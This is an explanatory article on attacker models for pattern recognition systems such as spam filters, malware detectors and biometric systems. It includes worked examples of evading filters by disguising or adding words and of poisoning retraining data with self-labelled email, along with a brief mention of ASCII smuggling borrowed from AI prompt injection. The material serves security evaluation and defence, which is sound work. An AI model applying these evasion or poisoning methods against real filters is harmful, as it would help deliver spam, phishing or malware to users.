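# Attacker models for pattern recognition systems and their use in anticipating attacks

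## How pattern recognition systems are built and why designers model attackers

A pattern recognition system turns raw data into measurements and uses them to assign each item to a class. Spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems all work this way, and all of them have attackers, who gain something when the system gets an item wrong and can change what they send to it. An attacker model is a set of explicit assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Designers use these assumptions to work out which attack she would choose. This helps them look for weaknesses before they deploy a system, and sometimes lets them describe attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

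Much of the work on these models comes from a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy, whose members had earlier worked on spam filtering. A spam filter is also the easiest example to follow from start to finish.

### One email through a spam filter

*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) divides the building of a pattern recognition system into five steps: data acquisition and pre-processing, feature extraction, model selection, classifier training, and classification with any post-processing.

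Acquisition and pre-processing come first. The mail server receives a message, and software separates the header, subject, body and attachments, removes the formatting and splits the text into words. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, explain that designers usually discard punctuation and very common words at this stage and reduce the remaining words to their stems.

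The next step is feature extraction. A feature is a single measurement of an item. The simplest scheme for text is the "bag of words", which ignores word order. The designer draws up a vocabulary from a collection of past emails, and each new email becomes a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every vocabulary word it contains and a 0 for every word it doesn't.

That vocabulary can run to tens of thousands of words, many of them useless for telling spam from legitimate mail. Feature selection means choosing a subset for the classifier to use. It is part of model selection, in which the designer also decides what kind of classifier to build. In an example from *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014), the designer picks words by information gain, and compares subsets of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. Information gain measures how much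 knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about an email's class.

Training requires examples with labels, that is, past emails that somebody has already marked as spam or legitimate. A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

Here each x is the 1 or 0 for one word, each w is that word's weight, and w₀ is a constant that sets the threshold. The system classifies an email as legitimate if g(x) is below zero and as spam otherwise. Training means searching for weights that classify the labelled examples well. It tends to give positive weights to words typical of spam and negative weights to words typical of legitimate email.

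Suppose training has produced a weight of 2.0 for "cheap", 1.5 for "pills" and −1.8 for "meeting", with a constant of −1.0. An email that offers cheap pills scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 and goes to the spam folder. The spammer can lower this score with two changes that a human reader would barely notice. If she writes "che4p" instead of "cheap", the first feature drops to 0, because the vocabulary has no such word, and the score falls to 0.5. If she also adds "meeting" at the bottom, the score falls to −1.3 and the email reaches the inbox.

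The last step is to retrain the filter, because spam changes. The operator collects recent emails, labels them and fits the weights again. Once enough of these emails contain "che4p", the misspelling becomes a feature with its own positive weight.

### What ordinary testing assumes

Before releasing a filter, designers want to know how many mistakes it will make. Testing it on the training emails would make it look more accurate than it is, since its weights were fitted to those emails. Designers therefore hold back some labelled emails as test data. In k-fold cross-validation, a common method, they divide the collection into k parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They then average the k scores to get their estimate.

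That estimate is a good guide to performance in operation only if future emails resemble the ones in the collection. This assumption, called stationarity, is that the training data, the test data and the data seen in operation all follow the same probability distribution. It holds well enough for many tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, whose shapes do not change in response to the system.

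Biggio and colleagues point out that an intelligent, adaptive attacker makes a classification problem highly non-stationary, and that designers can hardly predict how many attacks will come or of what kind. Data can also drift without an attacker, as when the topics of legitimate mail shift over the years, but that drift does not depend on the classifier's weights. A spammer who discovers that "cheap" counts heavily against her will change that word first, because that edit does the most to get her message past the filter. A filter can therefore do very well in cross-validation and still fail after a handful of edits, and the designer could not tell this from the test score.

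The attacker can break the assumption during training or after it. In an evasion attack, she changes an input so that a trained system misclassifies it, as when a spammer writes "che4p" for "cheap". In a poisoning attack, she manipulates the training data so that the system learns something wrong. She can do this when the system is retrained. For example, a spammer could send junk full of everyday business words. Once the operator labels it as spam and retrains the filter on it, the filter treats those words as stronger signs of spam, even though legitimate senders need them. Older papers call evasion "exploratory" and poisoning "causative".

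### Image spam

The best-documented contest between spammers and filter designers began once text filters had become reasonably good. Spammers started putting their message in a picture attached to the email, which the recipient's mail program displayed. They left the body empty or filled it with random words to mislead a text classifier, so the filter's word features no longer measured the spammer's actual message.

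Accounts differ on when image spam started. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates it to 2005, while *Wham, Spam, Thank You Ma'am*, by the antivirus entrepreneur Eugene Kaspersky (2012), calls it a mass phenomenon by 2003. Its growth is better documented. Of roughly 21,000 spam emails that Fumera and colleagues received in their own mailboxes between October 2004 and August 2005, 4% had images attached. Between April and August 2006, the figure was 25%. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) reports that image spam peaked in January 2007 at nearly 52% of all spam.

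Filter companies first responded with signatures, which are short codes computed from a file that let a filter recognise a known spam image when it reappears. Any change to the file defeats the signature, and spammers soon had tools that altered a colour or border in every copy they sent, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007).

The other response was optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into text. Fumera and colleagues proposed extracting the words from attached images and passing them to the same kind of text classifier that handled the body. They noted that spammers could defeat OCR with noisy backgrounds or distorted letters that people could still read, as in the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. But they had seen no spammer doing this and judged the problem "not of immediate concern".

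Their paper appeared in December 2006. In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) listed three kinds of obfuscation that were in wide use by November 2007: randomly coloured text on a striped background, letters shifted up and down over random shapes, and thin lines in the background colour that cut across the characters. They wrote software to imitate all three at increasing strengths, keeping even the strongest readable by a person, and attached the resulting images to 1,779 real spam emails. SpamAssassin, the open-source filter they tested, adds up points from many rules and labels an email as spam when the sum exceeds 5. Its OCR module contributes 3 points if it finds a suspicious keyword in an image. The module caught every unobfuscated image. At full strength, the shifted letters got about a third of the images past it, and the other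 two techniques got all of them past.

The whole filter, in its strongest configuration, still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails whose images had fooled the OCR module, because other rules, such as checks of internet blacklists, still added points. On real image spam, the OCR module raised the detection rate by only 6 percentage points. An attack that defeats one component may do only modest damage to the whole system, so a designer needs to measure the effect on both.

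Researchers then turned to the visual features of the image. In *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007) proposed detecting signs of obfuscation, such as broken or merged characters and noise that interferes with the letters. These signs are evidence of spam because legitimate senders have little reason to obscure their own text.

Symantec's figure for image spam then fell to 37% of all spam in March 2007, 27% in April and 14.5% in June, and SC Media's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* gives 8% for July. Roli and colleagues leave the cause of the decline open. The countermeasures may have deterred spammers, or the images may have taken too much time to generate and too much bandwidth to send.

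Kaspersky rejects half of that. He argues that conditions for sending heavy images had never been better, because bandwidth was growing fast and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) had made sending almost effortless. In his view, spammers gave up images because sending more plain text had become easier still. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a third explanation. Much image spam promoted penny stocks, and the SEC had suspended trading in dozens of the companies concerned. Consumerist's *SEC Cracking Down On Stock Spam* (2007) quotes the SEC's chairman crediting this enforcement with a 30% drop in financial spam. In Kiplinger's *Stock-Scam Crackdown*, a spokesman for the email security company Postini was unconvinced, pointing to a massive stock-spam attack in August, after the SEC's main action in March.

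The timing favours better filters as the explanation for the decline in image spam, at least for 2007. Image spam had already lost more than a quarter of its January share by March, when the SEC acted, and changes in botnets and bandwidth seem too gradual to explain a fall from 52% to 8% in six months. Symantec found spam steady at around 65% of email in June, but spammers had moved their pictures to photo-sharing sites and linked to them, or hidden them inside PDF files, as one would expect if image attachments no longer got through. Virus Bulletin's *Average spam message size at record low* (2008) likewise suggests that spammers had concluded that images were not working. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sold filters, though Kaspersky, which also sold them, gives filters less of the credit.

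### The reactive and the proactive cycle

Roli and colleagues use image spam to illustrate what they call a reactive arms race. The attacker analyses the system and devises an attack. The designer then analyses the attack and counters it, typically by retraining the classifier on the new samples or by adding features that detect them. The attacker studies the improved system, and the cycle repeats.

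Attackers are still adapting to filters. Phishing emails now hide their links in QR codes, which are images and so escape many tools that scan for suspicious addresses. Microsoft's count of such attacks rose from 7.6 million in January 2026 to 18.7 million in March, according to ETV Bharat's *QR Code Phishing Fastest-Growing Email Threat In Q1 2026, Microsoft Warns* (2026). Some filters analyse images, so attackers have begun to build QR codes from ordinary text characters, as Arab48's *هجمات تصيّد جديدة تستخدم رموز "QR" لتجاوز أنظمة الحماية* (2026) reports. Attackers also still disguise words, as they did with "che4p". *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how they now do this with invisible characters, before an email filter parses the text.

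The weakness of the reactive cycle is that the designer learns of each attack from its victims. In the proactive cycle the designer plays both parts before anyone deploys the system:

1. Model the attacker, by stating her goal and what she knows and can do.
2. Simulate the attack that follows from those assumptions.
3. Evaluate its impact on the system.
4. Develop a countermeasure if the impact is serious enough to need one.

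The designer then repeats the process on the improved design, because a countermeasure may open weaknesses of its own.

In 2006, a designer of the OCR module could have assumed a spammer who wants people to read her message and filters to miss it, knows that the filter uses OCR, and can alter any pixel as long as the text stays legible. The designer could then have simulated the attack by adding noise in steps and measuring the detection rate, much as Biggio and colleagues did with SpamAssassin in 2007. This test did not require waiting for a real spammer to attack. Fumera and colleagues had already named the attack but had not measured how much harm it would do.

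The proactive cycle is based on a principle that security engineers call security by design. Under this principle, designers should build a system that holds up even when the attacker knows how it works, and should justify any secret they do rely on. The opposite approach, security by obscurity, protects a system by keeping its workings secret. Kaspersky, for example, declines to explain his company's image filter in full because spammers read blogs too. Such secrets can help, but they leak, and a system that depends on them may have no other defence. SpamAssassin could never rely much on secrecy, since anyone can download it, read its rules and test a message against it.

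Roli and colleagues expect the proactive cycle to delay each step of the reactive race, because an attacker who finds the obvious weaknesses closed needs more time, skill and resources to find others. The system should then stay useful for longer, with less supervision and less severe vulnerabilities. This expectation rests on reasoning, not measurement, and some theorists hold that a good reactive defence can be enough. Roli and colleagues present the proactive cycle as a complement to the reactive one, and they concede that it does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. For example, a designer who simulated noisy images in 2006 would have been ready for them but would have had no warning of the PDF files and the photo-sharing links, because the simulation assumed that the spammer attaches a picture and alters its pixels.

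## The attacker model: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

A designer who tests a spam filter with noisy images has already made assumptions about the spammer. The designer must state these assumptions precisely to calculate which attack the spammer would choose.

### The taxonomy behind the model

The model builds on a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 and Huang and colleagues extended in 2011. The taxonomy classifies attacks by their influence, the security violation they cause and their specificity.

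An attack's influence is either causative (poisoning) or exploratory. A causative attack always involves training data and can also involve test data. Evasion is the main exploratory attack, but an attack that consists only of sending queries and studying the answers is also exploratory.

The security violation is the harm done. An integrity violation lets malicious items through. An availability violation makes the system fail its legitimate users, for instance when a spam filter hides so many of their invoices that they switch it off. A privacy violation leaks confidential information, such as the fingerprint data of someone enrolled in an access system.

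An attack's specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. A fraudster who needs one fake invoice to reach one accountant is making a targeted attack, while a spammer who sends a million messages and does not mind which of them arrive is making an indiscriminate one.

In these terms, the email offering "che4p" pills was an exploratory attack on integrity, and junk email full of everyday business words is a causative attack on availability. These labels help researchers compare attacks, but they don't specify what an attacker will do. Two spammers can both carry out indiscriminate evasion attacks on integrity, but if one has read all of the filter's weights and the other is guessing, they will probably change different words.

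In their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues kept the taxonomy and added what a designer needs to apply its terms. They expressed the attacker's goal as a quantity, listed what she might know, set limits on what she can change, and assumed that she picks the best attack within those limits. Earlier papers had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively, and mostly for one application at a time.

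### The goal

The goal takes the form of an objective function, which scores every possible attack by how well it serves the attacker. The violation and the specificity determine what the function measures. For an indiscriminate integrity violation, it could be the fraction of malicious items that the system classifies as legitimate. For a targeted privacy violation, Biggio and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to obtain one user's biometric data using as few queries as possible, so the function has to reward obtaining the data and penalise the number of queries.

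Designers often replace the attacker's real goal with a quantity that is easier to calculate. A spammer cares whether her email reaches the inbox, which is a yes-or-no outcome. Biggio and colleagues instead have her minimise the filter's score g(x) in their spam example. Each useful edit lowers the score a little, so the designer can tell which edits bring the email closer to the inbox even while it still counts as spam.

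### Knowledge

The designer states separately whether the attacker knows each of the following:

- the training data
- the feature set, such as the vocabulary of a spam filter
- the learning algorithm and the kind of classifier it produces
- the learned parameters, such as the weight of each word
- feedback from the system, such as the labels it gives to emails she sends as a test

The attacker may know any of these fully, partly or not at all. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume that they can keep very little hidden from her, in line with security by design.

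The knowledge an attacker needs depends on the attack. A spammer who wants to evade a linear filter and already knows its weights gains nothing from the training data or from test emails. For poisoning, the current weights are much less useful, because retraining will replace them. The attacker needs the training data and the learning algorithm to predict the weights the system will learn once her own data are added to the training set.

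### Capability

To specify capability, the designer states whether the attacker's influence is causative or exploratory and whether she can change the class proportions, meaning the shares of spam and legitimate email in the data. The designer also states how many training and test samples the attacker controls in each class, which features she can change, and how far she can change them.

The application limits how an attacker can change features. Malware, for example, has to keep working after the attacker disguises it. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) studies attacks on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps whose features include the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code. An attacker can safely request extra permissions or add a web address inside code that never runs. Removing features is much harder, since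 an app that no longer requests a permission it needs will stop working.

Some limits on an attacker's capability restrict her less than they appear to. One of Biggio and colleagues' examples is a network intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like from recent packets, using the frequencies of the byte values in each packet as features. An attacker wants it to learn that her intrusions are normal, but if she sends real intrusions during training, another tool may catch them. Instead, she can send an intrusion packet with its bytes shuffled. The shuffled packet is harmless, so nothing flags it, and it has exactly the same features as the intrusion.

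### From the assumptions to an attack

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, combine these parts in one expression:

maximise W(A′; θ) over all A′ in Φ(A)

A is the set of samples the attacker starts with, such as her original spam emails. Φ(A) is the set of all manipulated versions of A that her capability permits, and A′ is one of them. The objective function W measures how well A′ serves her goal, judged by her knowledge, θ (theta). The attack strategy is the A′ with the highest W. It specifies how the class proportions change, what fraction of each class she manipulates and what she does to the features.

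In the previous section's example, A is the single email that offered cheap pills and scored 2.5 on a filter with weights of 2.0 for "cheap", 1.5 for "pills" and −1.8 for "meeting". Φ(A) contains every version that differs from it by at most two words, added or disguised, and W is minus the score. Because the filter is linear, the attacker can find the best version without a search. She goes through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight, disguising those that count against her and adding those that count in her favour, until she has used up her edits. She therefore makes the same two edits as before, disguising "cheap" and adding "meeting", which lowers the score to −1.3. Disguising both "cheap" and "pills" would lower it only to −1.0. With one edit she could get no lower than 0.5, and the email would still go to the spam folder.

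### A spammer who labels her own email

Poisoning takes more work because the attacker has to anticipate how the system will learn. Xiao and colleagues describe a realistic way to do it. Some spam filters retrain on labels from their users, so an attacker can open accounts with the email provider, send herself any emails she likes and mark them as legitimate.

Suppose the filter retrains on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails from other users, plus whatever she contributes. It gives each word a weight equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of spam containing it to the share of legitimate email containing it. It classifies an email as spam if the weights of its words add up to more than 4. "Pills" occurs in 500 of the spam emails and 10 of the legitimate ones, so its weight is ln(10% ÷ 0.2%) = 3.91. "Cheap" occurs in 1,000 of the spam emails and 100 of the legitimate ones,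 so its weight is ln(20% ÷ 2%) = 2.30. The spammer is planning a campaign that contains both words and no others from the filter's vocabulary. Its score is 6.21, so the filter would classify it as spam.

| Part of the model | Assumption about this spammer |
|---|---|
| Goal | A targeted integrity violation: make the score of her campaign email as low as possible after retraining |
| Training data | She cannot see other users' email |
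| Feature set | She knows that the filter records which words occur |
| Learning algorithm | She knows the formula for the weights |
| Learned parameters | She does not know the current weights |
| Feedback | She sees which folder her own test emails land in |
| Influence | Causative: she adds training data and sends the campaign email unaltered |
| Class proportions | Her emails raise the legitimate share from 50% to 50.5% |
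| Number of samples | She adds 100 emails, about 1% of the training data, and cannot touch anyone else's |
| Features | She can use any words, but before retraining the provider discards emails marked as legitimate that contain both "cheap" and "pills" |

Since the provider would discard any planted email with both words, she has to decide how many of her 100 emails should contain "pills" and how many "cheap". If n contain "pills" and the rest "cheap", the legitimate class will have 10 + n emails with "pills" and 200 − n with "cheap". Her campaign's score is lowest when the product (10 + n)(200 − n) is highest, which happens at n = 95. Each word then occurs in 105 emails in that class. The weights fall to 1.58 and 2.27, the campaign scores 3.85, and the filter lets it through. An even split would leave the score at 4.06, just over the limit. Nearly all her emails should go to "pills" because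 few legitimate emails contained it to begin with, so each one she adds makes a large difference.

This spammer can choose her own labels, which many poisoners cannot. Xiao and colleagues mention malware collections that researchers gather with honeypots (machines deliberately left open to infection) and then label with antivirus software. An attacker can plant files in such a collection, but she has to design them so the antivirus software gives them the label she needs.

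### Perfect and limited knowledge

The calculation above used the true word counts, which the spammer does not have. It shows what she could do with perfect knowledge, the worst-case assumption that she knows everything relevant about the system. For attacks on feature selection, Xiao and colleagues write perfect knowledge as θ = (D, X, h, L), where D is the training data, X is the features, h is the selection algorithm and L is the criterion it uses to compare subsets of features.

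A less informed attacker can do no more damage than one with perfect knowledge. A less informed spammer picks her emails from the same permitted set Φ(A) as a perfectly informed one, who could therefore have picked the same emails. So if a perfectly informed spammer can't bring the score below 3.85, a less informed one can't either.

That limit holds only for the goal and capability assumed in the model. A spammer with enough accounts to plant 200 emails could push the score lower, and the calculation does not cover a competitor who marks a company's invoices as spam so that its customers never see them. The designer also has to find the best attack. This is easy with two words and a formula, but for more complicated systems a computer search may miss it, and the simulation will then underestimate the worst-case damage.

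Designers can also make pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's capability. When Biggio and colleagues model impostors who present a fake face or fingerprint to an access system, they assume that the fake matches as well as a real one. This saves them from manufacturing fakes, but they concede that the assumption may be too pessimistic.

In the limited-knowledge case, the attacker typically lacks the training data D. She collects surrogate data, which Xiao and colleagues call D̂, ideally from the same source as the real data. She builds her own copy of the system from D̂ and works out the best attack on the copy. The designer then tries that attack on the real system.

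Suppose the spammer has 500 legitimate emails from ordinary users, with "pills" in 2 and "cheap" in 9. Scaling up to 5,000 emails, she would estimate 20 and 90, while the true counts are 10 and 100. She would then put "pills" in 85 of her emails and "cheap" in 15, and her campaign would score 3.86 on the real filter, almost as good as with perfect knowledge. If she had instead collected her emails from a pharmacists' mailing list, her scaled counts might be 100 for "pills" and 10 for "cheap". She would then put "pills" in 5 emails and "cheap" in 95, and her campaign would score 5.18 and go to the spam folder.

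A designer can measure how much protection comes from keeping the training data secret by comparing attacks that use the real data with attacks that use surrogate data. If the surrogate data work nearly as well, secrecy adds little protection. Xiao and colleagues measured the difference between the two kinds of attack for feature selection.

There are many degrees of knowledge between none and perfect. Demontis and colleagues simulate five attackers of Drebin:

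- One sends her malware unchanged.
- One runs it through DexGuard, a commercial tool that app developers use to make their code hard to read.
- One knows the features and has surrogate data, and makes her malware resemble harmless apps.
- One also knows the learning algorithm, so she can train a surrogate classifier and attack that.
- The last has perfect knowledge, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

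As an attacker learns more, her estimate of the classifier improves and she needs fewer changes to evade it.

### Whether attackers are rational

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker acts rationally, choosing the attack with the highest W given her goal, knowledge and capability. Without this assumption, a designer would have a list of permitted attacks but no reason to expect one rather than another.

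Assuming that the attacker optimises is safe for measuring the worst case, because a careless attacker with the same goal and limits can do no more damage than a perfectly informed one who chooses well. The assumption is less safe for predicting what will happen, because many real attackers reuse old malware or run somebody else's tool instead of optimising. Such tools can also fall outside the model's limits. The optimising attackers in Demontis and colleagues' study make a limited number of careful changes, while DexGuard rewrites large parts of an app without regard to what Drebin measures. The researchers could not predict how well DexGuard's changes would work, so they tested them separately.

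"Rational" also means less here than in everyday speech. The spammer who relied on the pharmacists' list was rational because she made the best choice on the evidence she had. A vandal who wants to annoy strangers is also rational if she does it efficiently. The greater risk is that the designer has chosen the wrong objective function. Kaspersky, for example, explained the decline of image spam by saying that plain text had become easier to send. If he is right, an attacker model that counted only delivered messages would have wrongly predicted that spammers would keep sending images as long as they got through. A designer can add penalties to W, as in the example of the attacker who wants to send few queries, but must then estimate how much an unknown attacker values time and bandwidth.

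### How recent work describes attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for voluntary use. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), keeps availability, integrity and privacy as the attacker's main goals and adds misuse for generative systems, such as chatbots. It also widens availability to include attacks that slow a system down or make it use more energy, even if it classifies everything correctly. Privacy has become more important since 2015, when Xiao and colleagues called privacy attacks on machine learning "very speculative". The NIST taxonomy covers four kinds in detail, including the reconstruction of training data and the copying of a model.

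Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' knowledge into three levels. White-box attackers know everything, which corresponds to perfect knowledge. Black-box attackers know almost nothing and can at most send queries. Gray-box attackers are in between. One common type knows the features and has data from the same distribution as the training data, much like Xiao and colleagues' limited-knowledge attacker.

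NIST also lists six capabilities: control of training data, test data, the model or the source code, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit", meaning the attacker cannot choose the labels of the samples she plants. The 2014 framework describes capability as control over data and does not include control of the model or source code. These matter more now that developers build on models and code from other people. The NIST list provides a shared vocabulary, but it does not specify how many samples an attacker controls or how far she can change them. A designer would have to add those numbers before calculating an attack.

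Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), question the assumption, common to most earlier work, that each attacker works alone. They describe an attacker by seven characteristics: her objective, her role, whether she breaks the rules of that role or only observes, whether she adapts to the system's answers, what she knows about the model, how many queries she can send, and what data she has. The role is the most distinctive addition. She might own some of the data, supply code, train the model or be a customer, and each role gives her different opportunities.

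| | Biggio and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Duddu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An objective function | A type of violation | One of nine risks, such as evasion or model copying |
| Knowledge | Five items, each stated separately | White-, gray- or black-box | Separate scales for the model and the data |
| Capability | Control over training and test data | Six kinds of control or access | Role, conduct, adaptiveness and number of queries |
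| Limits on quantity | Number of samples and size of changes | None | Number of queries |

Collusion means that one attacker's results help another. Someone looking for an input that evades a classifier may send it thousands of queries and discard the answers once she succeeds. A second attacker who wants to copy the classifier could use those answers as training data, so the two could split the cost of the queries or trade. Duddu and colleagues' evidence that attackers would do this comes from other settings, such as criminal markets for stolen data, rather than from recorded cases against machine learning systems. They do show that collusion could help an attacker. In one experiment, an attacker tried to infer whether the proportion of men in a set of training photographs was 45% or 55%. She was right 70% of the time on average when she used models she had trained independently, though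 this varied widely between runs, and 99% of the time when she used models copied from the target.

Here the first attacker supplies knowledge, which a designer who tests against perfect knowledge has already allowed for. Duddu and colleagues likewise find that an attacker with full access to the model does not need a partner to copy it. But collusion can also combine capabilities. One attacker may poison the training data so that another can evade the system more easily. A test against an evader who knows everything but controls only her own inputs would miss this. Biggio and colleagues' model can represent the pair as a single attacker who controls both training and test data, if the designer thinks to combine them.

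## Simulating an attack to measure a system's security

A designer can use an attack strategy to work out which emails a spammer would send. To find out how much harm those emails would do, the designer builds training and test data that contain the attack, then measures performance in the usual way. Biggio and colleagues set out a general procedure for this in a 2014 paper. Before that, researchers often had to start over for each new application and could hardly compare their results with earlier ones, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014).

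### Two filters that look equally good

A constructed example shows why the extra test is worth doing. Two linear filters give the same spam email a score of 3.0 and let through any email that scores below 0. The first filter gives two of the email's words weights of 2.0 and 1.5, with a constant of −0.5. The second gives five of its words a weight of 0.7 each, with the same constant. The email's other words add nothing to either score, and no other word in either filter's vocabulary has a weight larger in magnitude than these. The spammer knows the weights and disguises the heaviest words first.

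| Words changed | Score on the first filter | Score on the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 (passes) | 1.6 |
| 3 | | 0.9 |
| 4 | | 0.2 |
| 5 | | −0.5 (passes) |

The spammer needs two changes to get past the first filter and five to get past the second. An ordinary test would not reveal this difference, because both filters catch the original email by the same margin. Biggio and Roli recount that before 2010 several groups had proposed addressing this weakness by training linear filters to spread their weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

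### Good words and bad words

The spammer in the example obfuscates "bad" words, which count against her. She could also insert "good" words, which are typical of legitimate email. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many good words a spammer needs when she does not know the filter's weights and has to find the words herself.

They trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately by comparing how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate email. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate email, logistic regression let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

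Padding spam with random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers were already doing it that a random word made an email look more like spam. Words that were common in public texts, such as news articles, but rare in spam worked much better. Spammers who could send test emails and see the filter's verdict did better still. They turn a legitimate email into spam one word at a time until the filter only just blocks it. They then add dictionary words to that email one by one, and any word that gets it through is a good word. With many more test emails, they can also find the strongest good words.

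The table gives the number of words that got half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test emails in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| No test emails, best public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Logistic regression, the more accurate filter, was slightly harder to fool than naive Bayes when the spammer couldn't send test emails, but much easier to fool when he could, because its weights were extreme. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of what a typical blocked email needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained logistic regression with a stronger preference for small weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter remained easier to fool than naive Bayes.

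Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. The strongest attack on the logistic regression filter had cut the amount of spam it blocked by 99.9%. After retraining on data that included the padded spam, the filter blocked about as much as it had before the attack. That result depends on the spammer continuing to use words the filter has learned. Lowd and Meek acknowledge this, writing that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

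### A data model with manipulated samples

Lowd and Meek designed their test for one attack on one kind of system. To cover other attacks, Biggio and colleagues describe the data with three variables. Y is a sample's class, legitimate (L) or malicious (M), and X is its list of features. The third, A, is true (T) if the attacker has manipulated the sample and false (F) if she has not. It is a hidden variable, since a filter in operation receives X but never learns A. The joint distribution is

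p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A)

Each factor corresponds to one part of the attack strategy. The first, p(Y), gives the class proportions. The second, p(A | Y), gives the fraction of each class that the attacker manipulates. The third, p(X | Y, A), gives the distribution of the features in each class, separately for manipulated and unmanipulated samples.

Unmanipulated samples keep their original distribution:

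p(X | Y, A = F) = p_D(X | Y)

Here D is the data that the designer collected before any attack. The stationarity assumption behind ordinary testing therefore still holds for every sample the attacker does not change. The designer specifies the model separately for the training data and the test data, because evasion changes only the test data and poisoning may change only the training data.

The next task is to build data sets that follow the model. For an evasion attack on a spam filter, the designer would proceed like this:

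1. Split the collected emails into training and test data, for instance by cross-validation. Leave the training data as they are.
2. Sort the test emails into a pool of legitimate email and a pool of spam.
3. Apply the attack to a copy of each spam email, which creates a third pool of manipulated spam.
4. Draw a class at random from p(Y), then draw true or false from p(A | Y).
5. Pick an email at random from the pool that matches both draws, add a copy to the new test set and leave the original in the pool.
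6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the test set is large enough.

The designer then trains the filter, measures its performance on the new test set and averages the results over all the splits. If the designer has a formula for the distribution of the features, they can draw samples from it instead of from a pool.

Suppose that half of 1,000 test emails are spam and that the spammer disguises 40% of her messages. The procedure will draw about 500 legitimate emails, 300 ordinary spam emails and 200 disguised ones. If the filter catches 98% of the ordinary spam and 30% of the disguised spam, it catches 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 30% = 70.8% of all spam. If the spammer disguised only 10% of her messages, it would catch 91.2%. The result depends heavily on the fraction of spam that is disguised, which the designer has to choose.

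Some poisoning attacks need a different procedure because the best sample to plant often depends on what the system has already learned, including from samples planted earlier. For example, an attacker may gradually shift the stored template of a face recognition system. In such cases the designer first draws all the values of Y and A, then fills in the unmanipulated samples, then creates the attack samples one at a time.

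A designer can also extend the model to represent simultaneous attacks on different parts of a system by replacing the single variable A with several. If the distribution of unmanipulated samples changes over time, the model covers ordinary drift too.

Biggio and colleagues tried the procedure on three systems, with these settings:

| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint system | Intrusion detector |
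|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Indiscriminate evasion | Targeted evasion | Indiscriminate poisoning |
| Violation | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Manipulated share of malicious training samples | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Manipulated share of malicious test samples | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| What the designer varies | Number of words changed | Which trait the impostor fakes | Poisoned fraction of the training data |

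### Choosing a spam filter

In the first experiment, a designer has to choose among eight candidate models. Each pairs a linear classifier, either logistic regression or a support vector machine (SVM), with one of the four vocabulary sizes mentioned earlier, from 1,000 to 20,000 words. An SVM separates the classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.

The spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter. As in the earlier examples, she changes the most heavily weighted words first, up to a maximum number per email. Biggio and colleagues applied her changes directly to the lists of ones and zeros, without rewriting any emails, so the maximum represents her need to keep the message readable.

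The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. Biggio and colleagues trained each model on the first 10,000 in chronological order and tested it on the next 10,000.

Biggio and colleagues needed a measure of performance that does not depend on a single threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a filter catch more spam but also block more legitimate email. A ROC curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate email blocked at every threshold. They used the area under this curve (AUC) up to the point where the filter blocks 10% of legitimate email, because a filter that blocks more would be of little use. A perfect filter has an area of 0.1, and one with an area of 0.09 catches 90% of spam on average over that range.

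Without an attack, all eight models performed very similarly. As the spammer changed more words, the models' areas shrank at very different rates and reached zero after 30 to 50 changes, depending on the model. At zero, a filter catches no spam even if the operator accepts losing one legitimate email in ten. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly outperformed the other seven models at every attack strength, so a designer who ran this test would choose it, while ordinary testing would have given no reason to prefer any of them.

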